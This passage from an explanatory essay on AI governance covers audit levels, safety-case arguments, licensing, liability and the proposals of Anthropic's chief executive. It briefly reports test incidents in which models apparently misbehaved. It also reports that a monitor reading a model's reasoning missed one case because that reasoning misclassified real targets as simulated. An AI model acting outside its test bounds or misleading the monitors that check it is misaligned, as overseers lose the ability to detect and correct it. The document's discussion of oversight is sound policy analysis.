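Monitors need the same scrutiny. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in the incidents. But another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on that reasoning and wrongly classified the targets as simulated. A car's monitor that shares a camera with the model it supervises has the same weakness.

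Anthropic's tests before release had also shown no sign of misbehaviour this serious. The company has since added tests for it and set requirements for outside partners. But the incidents happened during testing, so a rule that applies only at release would have applied too late to prevent them.

### Audit levels and safety cases

In January 2026, a group led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed four AI assurance levels, which grade audits by how much the auditor can verify. They run from a time-limited assessment of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor.

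Such levels would make it harder to present a brief document review as a thorough investigation. Unlike safety integrity levels, they describe confidence in the audit's findings and do not set a required level of safety, so a top-level audit could establish with great confidence that a model is dangerous. The higher levels also need specialists with access to a company's most valuable secrets. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can avoid the strictest auditors, a problem that accreditation and a duty to publish the main findings would reduce but not remove.

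Another proposal is to require a safety case for each frontier model. McDermid and colleagues describe four arguments that other researchers have proposed for advanced models:

- **Inability:** the model cannot cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** safeguards would prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause it but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe.

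Inability is the easiest argument to make for a weak model, but it becomes harder to make as capabilities grow. Even for a weak model, McDermid and colleagues doubt how strong the argument can be when nobody fully understands the model. They are most sceptical of deference, because an adviser trained on similar data may share the model's blind spots. The Mythos 5 incident gives some support to that worry, since one AI system's reasoning misled another that was checking it.

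They see more promise in having a second team write a "risk case" against the developer's argument and giving both to the regulator. This would guard against the complacency that investigators found in the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. It costs more and requires a regulator able to judge between two technical arguments. For an open-ended model, the safety case would also have to state which uses it covers, and any other use would need its own argument. McDermid and colleagues therefore propose separate modules for the general model and for each system built on it, so that a hospital's case could draw on the developer's evidence without treating it as complete.

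### Licensing before release

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules to replace voluntary disclosure. Turan (2026) reports in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* that he proposed technical tests and audits for frontier models, "like airplanes", and government power to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

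Licensing would bind every company above the chosen threshold, including one that ignores voluntary promises. It could also prevent harm that a fine or recall would only address afterwards. Deciding what a model must do to pass is difficult, because there is no agreed way to translate a frontier model's test score into risk. An FAA engineer, by contrast, can compare a calculated failure rate with a fixed limit. A licence based on unreliable tests could give false reassurance.

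The regulator would need its own experts. The 737 MAX showed the risk of an agency depending on the manufacturer's knowledge. AI companies can also pay far more than governments for the same specialists. A change control plan like those for medical devices could reduce delays for routine updates if the regulator can specify which changes are routine.

The Trump administration has preferred to leave responsibility for safety with developers. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, suggested in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears of harm were overblown and "becoming a panic". The incidents weaken the case for relying on developers alone, since one of the companies most concerned with safety failed to isolate its own tests, but they don't show whether a government inspector would have noticed the open connection.

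### Liability and documents

Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts can already give voluntary standards some legal force. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. The receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be negligent for omitting a reasonable precaution, even if its competitors omit it too.

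Kierans and colleagues give the example of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which recommends a plan for halting the development or deployment of an unacceptably risky system. They think that many developers without such a plan already breach a duty of care. That goes too far, because a court may treat the guidance as evidence of good practice but does not have to, and the injured person would still need to show that the missing plan contributed to the harm.

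Such proof would be easier if developers kept the records that Kierans and colleagues propose, which cover a model's intended capabilities before training, unexpected capabilities that appear during it, and the reasons for each important safety decision. An investigator could then see who knew about a danger and when. In medicine, they note, patients struggle to establish whether the doctor or the software caused an injury, even when a doctor reviews the AI system's advice. The main objection is that companies will write records to protect themselves, much as Japanese nuclear operators followed formal procedures before Fukushima while avoiding "uncomfortable knowledge". Auditors would have to compare the records with what engineers did.

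Developers would get a cap on their liability in return for certified safety practices. The model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the US nuclear industry pays after an accident. A cap makes costs predictable and could persuade companies to accept outside inspection. But it doesn't limit the damage, and victims or taxpayers bear any costs above the cap. Nuclear operators also need a licence to run a reactor, so the Act offers weak support for using a cap instead of licensing.

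Some members of Congress want stricter liability. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna called for criminal as well as civil penalties, and that Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic can turn off its models now and in the future. Lieu's request is unusually easy to turn into a test for models on a company's own computers, but nobody could honestly certify that they can turn off copies that have left those computers.

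### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, Amodei set out principles for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, maintains that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build and govern it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek summary, describes five rules:

- Developers assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release.
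- Government agencies or licensed third parties carry out mandatory tests.
- Outside evaluators work inside companies with access like that of employees.
- A more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps improve future models.
- The government can block training or use if capabilities pass certain limits without matching safeguards.

The first and third rules apply before a model reaches the public, so they address a gap revealed by the test incidents. Unlike Kierans and colleagues, Amodei offers no liability cap in exchange, so companies would remain liable even when they followed the new rules. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could set stricter rules.

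Anthropic has adopted weaker or temporary versions of some measures. It plans to try a 14-day waiting period, about a sixth to a quarter of the proposed length, and has delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. These steps show that a company can slow down voluntarily, but Amodei wants a law because a developer that waits 90 days alone gives its rivals a 90-day advantage.

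Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. He argues in *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, that large developers can absorb the fixed costs while startups cannot, and that the plan does not suit the many small models that businesses customise. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion, but half that of a startup with $10 million.

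A law can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, as California did with its revenue threshold. It could also let a business that customises an approved model rely on the original assessment unless the changes affect the model's safeguards. But AI safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models are also risky, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards. An exemption broad enough to cover every startup would leave some dangerous models unchecked.

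Amodei's commercial interest is still a reason for caution. Anthropic already does much of what the plan would require, so the plan would disrupt it less than it would many competitors. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Legislators could follow that advice by having independent specialists set the thresholds and by publishing the reasons for them. Amodei's interest does not make the proposal wrong, however, and a company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask to remain liable.

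Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might not stop. A ban would not rely on imperfect tests, but enforcing it would still require someone to decide which models are too powerful and verify that other countries had stopped.

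A more practical weakness of the waiting period is that its value depends on what evaluators do in that time. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, and the company found it in August, while gathering records for METR. No one would have noticed it during a ninety-day wait unless the law also required evaluators to examine those records.
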